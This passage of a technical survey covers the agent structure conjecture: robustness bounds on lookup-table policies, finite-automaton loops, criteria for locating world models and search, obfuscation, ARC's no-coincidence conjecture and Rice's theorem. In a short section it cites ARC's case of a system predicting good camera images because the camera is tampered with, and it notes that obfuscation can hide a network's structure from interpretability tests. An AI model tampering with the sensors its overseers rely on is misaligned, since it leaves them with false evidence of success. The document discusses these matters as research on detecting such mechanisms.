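Each environment also comes with a finite set of goals, which larger environments keep. A goal can be anything, as long as each policy has a well-defined probability of achieving it from each starting state. A starting state and a goal together form an initial condition. If C_n is the set of all initial conditions in E_n, the performance of a policy π is

perf_n(π) = Σ P(π succeeds from c), summed over every c in C_n.

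This is a total rather than an average, so it never falls as n increases. It may stop growing, and it can grow at most as fast as the number of initial conditions. Cross defines robustness as this rate of growth, so a policy whose total grows like n² is more robust than one whose total grows like n, whatever they score in any particular environment. She can't define robustness by performance in a single environment, because for every finite environment there is a finite table that scores as close as we like to the best possible.

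For example, suppose E_n consists of n corridors, and corridor k has k forks in a row. The correct turn is left at odd-numbered forks and right at even-numbered ones. A wrong turn leads to a dead end, and the goal is always to reach the exit. A policy may start at any fork, so E_100 has 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 starts. (All corridors share one exit and one dead end. We can ignore starts at either, because they add the same amount to every policy's score.) A policy that alternates correctly succeeds from all 5,050. A policy that always turns left succeeds only if it starts at the last fork of a corridor and that fork has an odd number, so it succeeds from 50. In general, the alternating policy scores n(n + 1)/2 and the policy that always turns left scores about n/2, so the alternating policy is more robust.

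### The bound on lookup tables

A finite table doesn't specify an action for inputs that have no row, so Cross adds a default action for them. The result is a lookup-table policy. A default policy is a lookup-table policy with an empty table, so it takes the same action every time.

The input to a policy consists of the history so far and the goal, and therefore includes the initial condition. A finite table contains only finitely many inputs, so it mentions only finitely many initial conditions. Call their number K. From any other start, no input during the entire run has a row, and the policy takes its default action d at every step. So even if the table leads to certain success from all K of the starts it mentions,

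perf_n(table with default d) ≤ K + perf_n(always d).

K does not change as the environments grow. In the corridor example, a complete table for the first ten corridors, with "left" as the default, succeeds from all 55 starts in those corridors, which is 50 more than always turning left. With a thousand corridors, the table's advantage over always turning left is still 50. It succeeds from 550 starts in total, compared with 500,500 for the alternating policy.

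A lookup-table policy is therefore no more robust than its own default action, so any policy more robust than every default policy isn't a lookup table. Cross acknowledges that a default policy may be very robust in some environments, but she expects more complex policies to do better in structured and complex environments.

Her condition is stricter than it looks, because growth rates ignore constant factors. Suppose each corridor has only one fork, and the correct turn is left in odd-numbered corridors and right in even-numbered ones. Always turning left succeeds from half of the starts, and a perfect policy succeeds from all of them. But both totals grow in proportion to n, so the perfect policy doesn't count as more robust and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

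The inequality in the proof covers this case. A table never leads its default policy by more than K, so any policy whose lead over every default policy grows without limit can't be a lookup table. In the shortened corridors, the perfect policy's lead is about n/2, which grows without limit.

No finite series of tests can establish a growth rate, but combining the inequality with Harwood's point about length gives a version that avoids the limit. If every row takes at least one bit, a million-bit program has at most a million rows, so it can lead its default policy by at most a million. In the original corridors, the alternating policy's lead passes a million at 1,415 corridors. A million-bit program that performs as well as the alternating policy there isn't a lookup table.

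### From robust behaviour to loops

The argument so far does not depend on how a policy works internally. To reach a conclusion about structure, Cross assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it reads. When the string ends, the automaton outputs the action assigned to its final state. At every step of a run, the policy encodes the whole history and the goal as a string, which the automaton reads from the beginning.

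A lookup table in this form can look like a tree. Take a table for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The automaton starts at the root, branches on the first and second symbols, and reaches a separate state for each string. Any further symbol sends it to a default state, which it never leaves. Cross calls such a state absorbing. This tree has eight states. If 00, 10 and 11 share one action, 01 has another, and strings of fewer than two symbols also get the default action, merging equivalent states leaves six.

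If a policy isn't a lookup table, it can't give the same action on all but finitely many inputs, since that action could then serve as the default and the exceptions could form the table. There are only finitely many actions, so at least two of them must each have infinitely many inputs. For each of these actions, some inputs must be longer than the number of states in the automaton. The automaton must enter some state twice while reading such an input, so each of the two actions can be reached by a path that contains a loop.

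Cross argues that the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops because the relevant states have different actions attached. This doesn't follow, because one loop can pass through both states. For example, an automaton with two states, "odd" and "even", can switch between them at every symbol, taking one action after strings of odd length and another after strings of even length. Infinitely many inputs lead to each action, but the automaton has only one loop, which goes from "even" to "odd" and back.

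This automaton can even satisfy the robustness condition. In the original corridors, we can number all the possible histories, giving odd numbers to those that call for a left turn and even numbers to those that call for a right turn, and then encode each history as that many strokes. This is allowed because Cross requires only that different inputs have different encodings. If the "odd" state outputs left and the "even" state outputs right, the two-state automaton succeeds from every start and is more robust than either default policy, although it still has one loop.

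The post also lists three forms that the loops can take, and this list is safer than the claim about two loops. It consists of:

- two absorbing states
- a loop that passes through more than one state
- a loop from a state directly back to itself, where some other symbol leads out of that state

Every automaton whose behaviour isn't that of a lookup table has at least one of these features. Suppose an automaton has none of them. Its only loops are at absorbing states, and it has at most one absorbing state. It has finitely many other states and can't revisit any of them, so every sufficiently long string takes it to the single absorbing state. All but finitely many inputs therefore produce the same action, which is how a lookup-table policy behaves.

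According to Cross, the theorem's proof also works unchanged for a single finite environment that acquires more and more goals, and with slight changes for a sequence of separate environments. She adds that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack for extra memory.

### How little a loop tells us

Cross interprets the loops as a way of exploiting a nontrivial pattern in how actions interact with goals, but writes that this feature falls far short of what a policy would need to count as an agent. The odd-even automaton retains one bit about its input, which is not a model of the corridors. The encoding relates forks to turns, and the theorem does not cover the encoding.

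Loops are not a sign of competence either. If we swap the two actions of the odd-even automaton, it takes a wrong turn from every start and scores 0, but its loop is unchanged. The proof uses robustness only to show that a policy takes at least two actions infinitely often, and the rest follows from the finite number of states. Any incompetent policy that takes two actions infinitely often therefore also has one of the features on the list.

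A further difficulty is that the formal class of unstructured policies includes automata that exploit similarities between inputs. Cross introduces "atomic classifiers" as automata that make no use of such similarities, for example a shared substring or an even number of zeros, but under her formal definition, an automaton is an atomic classifier if and only if it behaves the same as some lookup-table policy. Suppose a chess program plays superbly for up to 300 moves and then always resigns. There are only finitely many games of that length, so an automaton with the same behaviour is an atomic classifier, even if it chooses moves by exploiting similarities between positions. The same is true of every system that eventually stops and repeats one action.

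The theorem therefore mainly distinguishes between two kinds of behaviour. The step from behaviour to structure follows from a general fact about finite automata and does not depend on goals or performance.

### Why finite automata are favourable ground

Many finite automata can produce the same behaviour, and the standard way to deal with this is to group histories. Two histories belong to the same group if the policy would act in the same way after both, whatever observations came next. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, concerns automata that accept or reject strings, but the same reasoning applies to policies. A finite automaton can produce a behaviour if and only if the number of groups is finite. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state per group and is unique apart from the names of its states.

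*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, another post from the Dovetail fellowship, gives the example of a policy that outputs 1 until it has observed two 1s in a row and outputs 0 from then on. Its histories fall into three groups: those that contain two 1s in a row, those that don't but end in a 1, and all the others. The smallest automaton for this policy therefore has three states. It is unique, and efficient algorithms can reduce any larger automaton for the policy to it.

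This also makes the list of three features more informative. A loop in a non-minimal automaton may be an accident of construction. For example, a default policy could alternate between two states that output the same action, and minimising the automaton would merge them. The minimal automaton of a lookup-table policy has one absorbing state and no other loops, since every long enough history belongs to the same group. So a minimal automaton has one of the three features if and only if its behaviour isn't that of a lookup table.

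But the minimal automaton depends only on behaviour. It shows which histories the policy treats alike, but not how any actual system is organised. If bubblesort and quicksort ran on lists of limited length, they would have the same minimal automaton. The automaton also doesn't show how memory is divided. A policy with 300 bits of memory may need up to 2^300 states, and the automaton represents each combination of bits as a single state, without indicating which bits describe the world and which encode a goal. It therefore doesn't reveal the modules in Wentworth's version of the conjecture.

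Finite memory also excludes some simple behaviour. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* considers a policy that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square. The gap between k² and the next square is 2k + 1, which is different for every k. The histories therefore fall into infinitely many groups, each needing its own state, so no finite automaton can produce the behaviour.

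In the comments, a reader asked what happens if the policy, a finite automaton, can write on its environment. A Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, is itself a finite automaton that reads and writes on an unlimited tape. The post's author agreed that if the environment records the policy's actions and later returns them as observations, the two together can do things the policy could not do alone. A planner that does part of its work in the environment, like a person with a notebook, might then need very little structure inside the policy.

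### What is lost with Turing machines

Cross suggests extending her result to more powerful machines, such as deterministic Turing machines. The half of her proof that concerns performance would carry over, because the bound on lookup tables uses only their finite number of rows and their default action. A sufficiently robust program of any kind therefore isn't a lookup table and must use at least two actions infinitely often.

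The other half would not carry over, because a program that searches a lookup table row by row also contains a loop, so loops don't distinguish tables from other programs. Long inputs also no longer require a policy's control states to encode the relevant distinctions, because the machine can store them on its tape.

General programs also have no equivalent of the minimal automaton. A behaviour may have several different shortest programs, and no algorithm can find a shortest program in every case. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it behaves like a lookup-table policy.

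Another direction Cross mentions is to assume more about the environments. She thinks well-chosen assumptions might make it feasible to show that a natural robustness criterion requires features that function like world models, search processes or representations of values. Such a proof would need a way to identify these features in a policy, and would have to show that they must occur, as the repeated-state argument does for loops.

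## Recognising a world model or a search process inside a program

A test for structure has to determine whether a program, a circuit or a neural network contains a world model, a search process and a stored goal. Altair's struct is a placeholder for such a test. Dovetail also wants to locate these parts, and in *Defining agents* the group asks for a formal criterion that determines whether a system contains an agent, where the agent is, and what other measurable properties the agent has.

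Input-output behaviour isn't enough to show that a program contains a world model or a search process. People often cite the Good Regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, as showing that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Wentworth gives no credit to solutions based on it, objecting that it establishes only behavioural equivalence. Labels in the code don't help either, since a variable called "world_model" might hold anything, and a trained network has no labels.

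### A part with a narrow interface

Wentworth's criterion identifies a part by what passes in and out of it. In a navigation program that contains a route finder, the rest of the program sends the route finder a destination and gets back a route. If nothing else passes between them, someone who knows the destination and the route learns nothing more about the route finder's inner workings by examining the rest of the program.

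Let X be the variables inside the candidate part, R the variables in the rest of the system and its environment, and B the variables at the interface. B is a Markov blanket around the part if

P(X, R | B) = P(X | B) · P(R | B).

An equivalent condition is that the conditional mutual information I(X; R | B) is zero. This quantity measures, in bits, how much we can still learn about X from R, or about R from X, once we know B. Suppose the route finder works backwards from the destination whenever the battery is low, but returns the same routes either way. We can then infer the state of the battery from the program's internal variables, but not from the destination and route. If the battery is low half of the time, whatever the destination and route, I(X; R | B) is one bit. Wentworth requires it to be approximately zero.

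A Markov blanket is easy to find if it can be any size. In a deterministic program, a part's internal state depends only on its starting state and on what has entered it since. If the starting state is fixed, the complete record of what entered is a blanket around any part, even an arbitrary set of logic gates. The criterion therefore depends on the interface being small and consisting of a goal and a plan, and Wentworth doesn't specify how small.

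The interface also can't consist only of a goal and a plan, because he wants the search process to query the world model. A route finder might read the lengths of 100,000 road segments to produce a route with 50 turns. The interface is no longer narrow once we count those readings as part of it. If we instead draw the boundary around the route finder and the map together, the interface is narrow, but we haven't separated the search process from the world model.

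The criterion also doesn't specify how a part gets from a goal to a plan. A stored list with a route for every destination has the same interface as a route finder. Wentworth requires a search process to handle a fairly broad range of goals, which makes such a list long, so we could exclude it by applying an argument from length like Harwood's to a part instead of a whole policy. But this leaves the same gap as before, since a short part that isn't a list might not be searching either.

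### Which questions a world model must answer

Whether a program passes a test for having a world model depends on which queries the model must answer, and Wentworth calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms up, so it can answer "Is the room warmer than 20 degrees?" If this is enough, every such thermostat has a world model. The strip can't answer "How warm will the room be in an hour if the heating stays on?" But if the test required correct answers to every question about the world, people would fail it too.

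A test also needs a rule for reading answers off the part, and an elaborate rule could make the predictions itself. For example, the rule could feed the temperature read from the metal strip into a detailed simulation of the building. The strip would then seem to answer the harder question, although all the knowledge of how buildings warm up would be in the rule.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Q Home asked why the goal should be outside the world model when it could be another object inside it. Q Home also asked how modelling and searching fundamentally differ, since the same heuristics might serve for both. In chess, the rule that a player with an extra queen usually wins helps a program both predict the result and choose a move.

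Another commenter, Tor Økland Barstad, pointed out that a system can convert a problem into a different one before solving it. A delivery company's planner might turn its streets and vans into a logical formula and then search for values that make the formula true. Barstad suggested that a very powerful optimiser might therefore never need to search within a world model. The formula arguably still encodes the streets, but a test would then have to recognise them in whatever encoding the system used.

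### Flint's program without a stored belief

Alex Flint described how to rewrite a program so that its world modelling and its planning are no longer separate. The original program works out how likely each candidate world is, stores the result, and then improves its plan by gradient descent, repeatedly changing the plan a little in the direction that reduces the expected loss. Flint's version starts with an arbitrary plan and repeats three steps:

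- Sample some world models.
- Score each one by how well it fits the data.
- Take a gradient step on the plan for each sampled model, weighted by its score.

For example, suppose a program must choose a point x on a road to leave a parcel. The recipient is at kilometre 0 in world A and at kilometre 1 in world B. The loss is the squared distance between the parcel and the recipient, which is x² in world A and (x − 1)² in world B. The data give world A a weight of 0.8 and world B a weight of 0.2.

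The explicit planner stores the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and minimises the expected loss, 0.8x² + 0.2(x − 1)². The slope is 1.6x + 0.4(x − 1) = 2x − 0.4, which is zero at x = 0.2.

The mixed program might start at x = 1, sample each world once per round, and multiply the slopes by a step size of 0.1. In the first round, world A contributes a slope of 1.6 and world B contributes 0, so x falls by 0.16 to 0.84. In the second round, the contributions are 1.344 and −0.064, so x falls to 0.712. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.2, and after 20 rounds x is about 0.209. If the program instead samples one world at random in each round, with equal chances, x fluctuates. But the two worlds' slopes are equal and opposite at x = 0.2, so x settles there if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

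Both programs arrive at x = 0.2, but the mixed program never stores an overall belief about which world it is in. While it handles a sample, it needs only the data, the current plan, one world model and that model's score. It doesn't have to calculate the weights 0.8 and 0.2, because only their ratio matters, and raw scores of 0.008 and 0.002 lead to the same plan with a larger step size. Flint thought that someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell the world model from the planning.

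The plan x = 0.2 gives the recipient's average position, which is all that this goal requires, but the individual weights that make up the belief can't be recovered from it. The plan equals the weight of world B only because there are two worlds one kilometre apart. If we add a world C with the recipient at kilometre 2, weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 lead to x = 0.2, and so do weights of 0.9, 0 and 0.1.

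### Whether the sampled models count

Q Home could not see how a program could use world models without creating them. The mixed program does create them, and each sampled model makes predictions about a possible world. But it has no single stored object that combines the models according to their fit, and its overall belief exists only as an average over many rounds. Whether this matters depends on whether the parts have to be separate in space or could be separate in time, which Q Home also asked.

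We can also draw a boundary in the program as Flint wrote it. If we put the sampling, the scoring and the losses in one box, the current plan goes in and a slope comes out. In the parcel example, this interface is one number in and one number out. The box also takes in observations, and the slope it returns gives the direction and strength with which the plan should move. If requesting this slope counts as querying a world model, the mixed program has one after all. But the box also contains the goal, which Wentworth wants to pass to the search process separately.

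Flint's construction therefore refutes definitions of a world model that require a stored overall belief, but not all definitions. He suspected that he could entangle modelling and planning further, but did not show how. He also assumes that both are some kind of gradient descent. If the expected loss has several local minima, the two programs may end up in different ones.

In a later reply to Q Home, Flint concluded that for every neatly separated agent there is another that is not neatly separated and reaches the same plan in the limit of time. A theorem based only on the quality of the final plan therefore can't show that the best agents are neatly separated.

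The programs differ in running time, because the mixed program generally needs more computation. Suppose one candidate world in a million fits the data. The explicit planner can score the million candidates once, keep the good one, and take a thousand gradient steps. The mixed program needs an average of a million samples for each useful step, so a thousand steps take about a billion samples. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version has to separate world modelling from planning.

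Such a result would have to cover many goals or many sets of data, because the most efficient program for a single parcel just prints 0.2. A stored belief saves work when the goal changes, because the program can reuse it, and it also helps when new data arrive. In the three-world example, when evidence rules out world C, the parcel should move from 0.2 to 0 if the weights were 0.9, 0 and 0.1, but stay at 0.2 if they were 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A program that kept only the plan could not distinguish these cases, and one that kept the raw data would have to score the candidates again. This makes Flint's suggestion plausible, but nobody has turned it into a theorem, and some problems have no fastest program for such a theorem to describe.

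### Deliberate disguise

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. The standard formal version, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions noticeably better than by guessing.

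Suppose Flint's two programs run for a fixed time and round their answers, so that they always return the same plan. We could write both as circuits, pad the smaller one until they are the same size, and obfuscate them. No efficient test could then find a stored belief in one noticeably more often than in the other.

This limit applies only to efficient tests. A definition of structure has to be a mathematical function, but it need not be quick to evaluate. Even if struct took astronomically long to evaluate, an engineer could still use Altair's bound to conclude that a system has agent structure, because the bound uses only running time, performance and length. The bound would not help the engineer find the world model or read the goal.

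Obfuscated planners are a further problem for Altair's bound. An obfuscated planner performs exactly as well as the original, so it passes the filter if the length cap allows for the extra code. For the bound to hold, the definition must then give it a high score, however thoroughly its parts are scrambled. Wentworth's version can treat it as a rare exception, since neither evolution nor ordinary training selects for obfuscation.

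Hiding a program's structure may not require elaborate design. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether any circuit can be obfuscated through simple, local random changes that preserve its function. They work with reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Their construction relies on a weaker obfuscator, which only hides random circuits of limited length, and on a new assumption about how long random reversible circuits look.

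Language models can also be disguised by lighter methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) lists shuffling the hidden units, applying a linear transformation to the table that turns words into vectors, and renaming the tokens, the units of text a model reads. A test that looked for a world model in a fixed location would fail after these changes. A good definition of a world model should not depend on such details, just as a definition of quicksort should not depend on the names of its variables.

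### Telling two mechanisms apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied a related question that may be easier to make precise. A system might predict that a camera will show smiling people because there will be smiling people, or because someone will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether an efficient algorithm could always tell from the system's internal workings which mechanism led to the prediction.

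ARC's best example of a hard case is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a random a below n, compute aⁿ, and check whether it leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, and so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A number can therefore pass either because it is prime or because it has a favourable set of divisors.

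Better tests can distinguish these cases. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, when n is an odd prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and −1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, but dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, by 561 leaves remainder 67, so 561 isn't prime. ARC has no obvious way to derive such a test automatically from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they had a robust one.

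ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient algorithms could not tell apart. The post still puts the chance at only about 20% that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, in some formal sense strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. One reason is that this would be a very striking fact about all circuits, and failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it. Another is that nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so it is hard to judge whether something is a counterexample.

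A positive answer to ARC's question would provide part of a test for agent structure. It might show that a system sometimes looks up a stored response and sometimes uses another method, but it would not show that the other method is search. The question also concerns different inputs to one program, whereas the agent structure conjecture requires a standard that applies across programs.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

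The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a more exact claim in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The claim builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

ARC's example of a coincidence uses a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output with the same ending. The chance that none of them did would be roughly

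(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs among roughly a million, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, and it is easy to see from its structure why P holds.

The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

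- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string.

The advice string is meant to point out the structure that explains the coincidence. V only has to find structure that could plausibly cause property P, not prove that the circuit has P. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false.

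Agent-like behaviour is arguably a coincidence of this kind, because very few randomly written programs would steer many different environments to the same outcome. If a no-coincidence principle covered steering as well as strings of zeros, every program that steers well would have some feature that explains its success. This would be a step from behaviour to structure, but the structure need not be a world model or a search process. A lookup table, for example, steers well because it has the right entries.

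The same problem came up in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. A commenter asked whether "the network has learned a compressed lookup table and interpolates on it" would count as an explanation of good performance. ARC replied that its current best guess at an explanation, a model of the network's internal activations, would include learned regularities such as "Barack" usually being followed by "Obama". An explanation could therefore consist largely of memorised facts.

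ARC concedes in a footnote that the conjecture is weaker than the idea behind it, because an algorithm could satisfy both conditions even if its advice strings have no natural interpretation as descriptions of structure. ARC also does not require explanations that people can understand, because it wants to use them in automated tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures.

### Evidence and progress since 2025

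The evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC reported in the same discussion that small random circuits with property P have very obvious structure, but this doesn't show whether large ones do too. ARC had earlier proved a similar principle for graphs with surprisingly many triangles, but considered that setting too simple to be interesting. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One sceptic in the discussion argued that most true mathematical statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true". ARC answered that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect in any circuit, which excludes most arbitrary facts.

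A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, given a plausible extra assumption. This result could count against the conjecture if the stronger versions were hard to believe. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied that the amplified version seemed plausible to him.

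In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a first step towards applying the conjecture to neural networks. The conjecture needs random circuits whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a property that looks rare may not be a coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson analysed wide networks with random weights and found that their outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh satisfies this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies it only after we subtract 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new property P for these networks, that none of a given set of inputs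 produces an entirely negative output.

Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the no-coincidence conjecture is true and its verifier is accurate, that would be evidence that rare behaviours induce detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. For the agent structure conjecture, this would be a warning that some capable systems may have no structure that any efficient test could confirm. But Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem concerns untrained networks, which have not yet learned to steer anything.

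ARC's more recent results also concern random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. The method approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, starting with averages and correlations and adding higher-order corrections for more accuracy. The paper proves that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a small enough target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. At least for random weights, then, analysing a network's internals can predict its behaviour more efficiently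 than running it, though this method doesn't divide the network into functional parts.

Finding explanations may be much harder in trained networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Even if both claims are true, someone would still have to decide which explanations describe a world model or a search process.

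The same question arises when researchers isolate parts of trained networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding a circuit, here a subgraph of a network, that meets a chosen standard of faithfulness to the whole network. The circuit is provably minimal in the sense that removing any single component makes it fail the standard. If someone built Flint's mixed program as a network, the circuit would presumably include all the components that sample, score and adjust the plan, since the program needs each of them. We could not tell from the guarantee which of them, if any, make up the world model.

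## What computability and complexity theory rule out

There are limits on what an algorithm can find out about a program, even with exact definitions of agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure. One of these limits, Rice's theorem, constrains any test for agents but has much less bearing on whether the agent structure conjecture is true. Wentworth expected people to offer the theorem as a disproof of the conjecture.

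### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem is about properties of programs that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that, for any nontrivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

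The proof relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program A and every input x, whether A eventually stops when it runs on x. Now suppose a checker could tell whether any given policy steers robustly. To find out whether A stops on x, we could write a policy that does the following whenever an observation arrives:

- Run A on x and ignore the result.
- Then take the action that some known good policy would take.

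If A stops, this policy takes the same actions as the good one, so it steers robustly. If A never stops, the policy never acts and steers nothing. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

This policy can get stuck before its first action, so it might seem unfair. If we consider only policies that always act, and test them for a fixed number of steps in a fixed, finite set of environments, we can run them and measure their performance. But the problem returns when robustness covers an unlimited range of environments, as in Winter Cross's definition.

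In the corridors that illustrated her theorem, the correct turns alternate between left and right. At step s of each run, a policy can simulate the first s steps of A on x, turning correctly if A has not stopped within those steps and left if it has. Every action now takes a finite time. If A never stops, the policy succeeds from all n(n + 1)/2 starts in the first n corridors. If A stops after h steps, the policy succeeds from at most h starts in each corridor, or hn in total. Anyone who could always tell whether a policy's total grows like n² or only like n could therefore solve the halting problem.

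Several papers extend Rice's theorem to systems that interact with a world. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) model robots as physical systems with programmable control, whose behaviour is an infinite stream of interactions. They show that, under what they call mild conditions, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it has a given nontrivial behavioural property, such as obeying a set of ethical rules. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a similar result for agents and tasks that a universal simulator can run step by step, with randomness supplied as an extra input. Both results concern behaviour, so they limit tests of whether a system is a capable optimiser, but not tests of whether it has agent-like structure.

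### Structure is a property of the program text

The Alignment Forum page *Rice's Theorem* explains that the theorem covers a program's final answers but not the procedure that produces them. For example, we can determine whether a program halts within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. Fox (2024) defines this distinction precisely in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He calls a trait of machines semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same function. All other traits are syntactic. Having exactly ten internal states is syntactic, and we can decide it by counting.

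Agent-like structure is a syntactic property if a planner has it and a lookup table with the same behaviour does not. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, so it doesn't show that agent-like structure is undecidable. Agent-like structure may still be undecidable, because a syntactic property can include requirements about behaviour. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program both has an even number of symbols and stops on every input.

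Wentworth's definition of a search process requires a part of the system to return good plans for a fairly broad range of goals, which is a condition on the part's behaviour. If the part can be any program and the range of goals is infinite, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether the part meets this condition. A decidable definition would have to recognise a search process from its form, or check its plans on only a limited set of goals.

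Fox uses his distinction against a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each query, and suspects that intelligence requires some limit on running time. Every program has slower equivalents, so any trait that requires such a limit is syntactic, and Rice's theorem alone can't show that it is undecidable.

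His objection removes an argument for undecidability, but a time limit alone does not make a trait decidable. A program could simulate A for n steps on each input of length n, then exceed its time limit if A has stopped. Deciding whether this program always meets its time limit would require solving the halting problem. A time limit helps much more if the inputs that count are also limited.

### When structure and behaviour coincide

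Rice's theorem affects the conjecture if we want a class of architectures to be both recognisable from program text and identical to a class of behaviours. When Garrabrant first asked his question, he wanted a class of agent-like architectures that could be specified equally well by function or by syntax, and he suspected that this conflicted with the spirit of Rice's theorem.

The conflict is easiest to see in a program that examines itself. Suppose a checker can read any program and correctly report whether it has agent architecture. By a standard technique, we can write a program that obtains its own text, gives it to the checker, and then acts on the report:

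- If the checker reports agent architecture, the program outputs 0 forever.
- Otherwise, the program steers as well as some known good policy.

If the programs with agent architecture were exactly the programs that steer well, the checker would be wrong about this program whether it answered yes or no. *Rice's Theorem* sketches a similar, general proof. The proof uses the fact that any computable way of rewriting programs leaves at least one program computing the same function as before.

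The conjecture, however, needs only one half of this equivalence. Good steerers must have agent architecture, but other programs may have it too. The checker can then consistently report that the self-examining program has agent architecture, even though that program outputs 0 forever. This result makes sense because the program contains a good policy that it never uses.

The full equivalence fails even if we allow a finite list of exceptions. Fox proves that adding finitely many other programs to a nontrivial semantic trait leaves it undecidable. But Wentworth's "very likely" allows infinitely many exceptions as long as they are improbable, and neither argument rules out a decidable definition with such exceptions.

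### Detecting agents and proving the conjecture

Even if no algorithm can detect every agent, it may still be true and provable that all capable optimisers are agents. Palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, provide an example of such a proof. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it recognises palindromes. Yet mathematicians have proved that every single-tape machine that does so needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to n², where n is the length of the string. The machine has to carry information across the middle of the tape to compare the two halves of the string, and each crossing carries only as much as its internal state can hold.

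This theorem shows that any machine that recognises palindromes must work in a certain way, even though no algorithm can decide which machines recognise them. The proof starts with an arbitrary machine that recognises palindromes, so it doesn't require a method for identifying one. A proof of the agent structure conjecture could likewise start with an arbitrary policy that steers robustly.

Because robust steering is undecidable, any reliable set of axioms leaves some programs whose robustness it can neither prove nor refute. Otherwise, we could decide whether any given program steers robustly by listing all possible proofs until we found one that settled the question. The axioms might still prove that every program that steers robustly has agent structure, and that theorem would apply to the unsettled programs too.

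Altair's list of possible theorems includes the statement that agent structure is formally undecidable. This could mean that no algorithm detects agent structure, or that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture. Each claim would need its own proof, and proving the second would first require stating the conjecture exactly.

Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program, because it rules out only a method that works for every program. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a forum post, asks whether the theorem prevents an agent from working out which decision theory another agent uses, or even which one it uses itself. It doesn't, and an agent might be able to analyse most of the agents it meets, especially if their designers wrote them in a restricted form or attached proofs of what they do. The decision theory an agent uses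 may also be a fact about its procedure, and the theorem doesn't cover such facts.

### Real systems are not arbitrary programs

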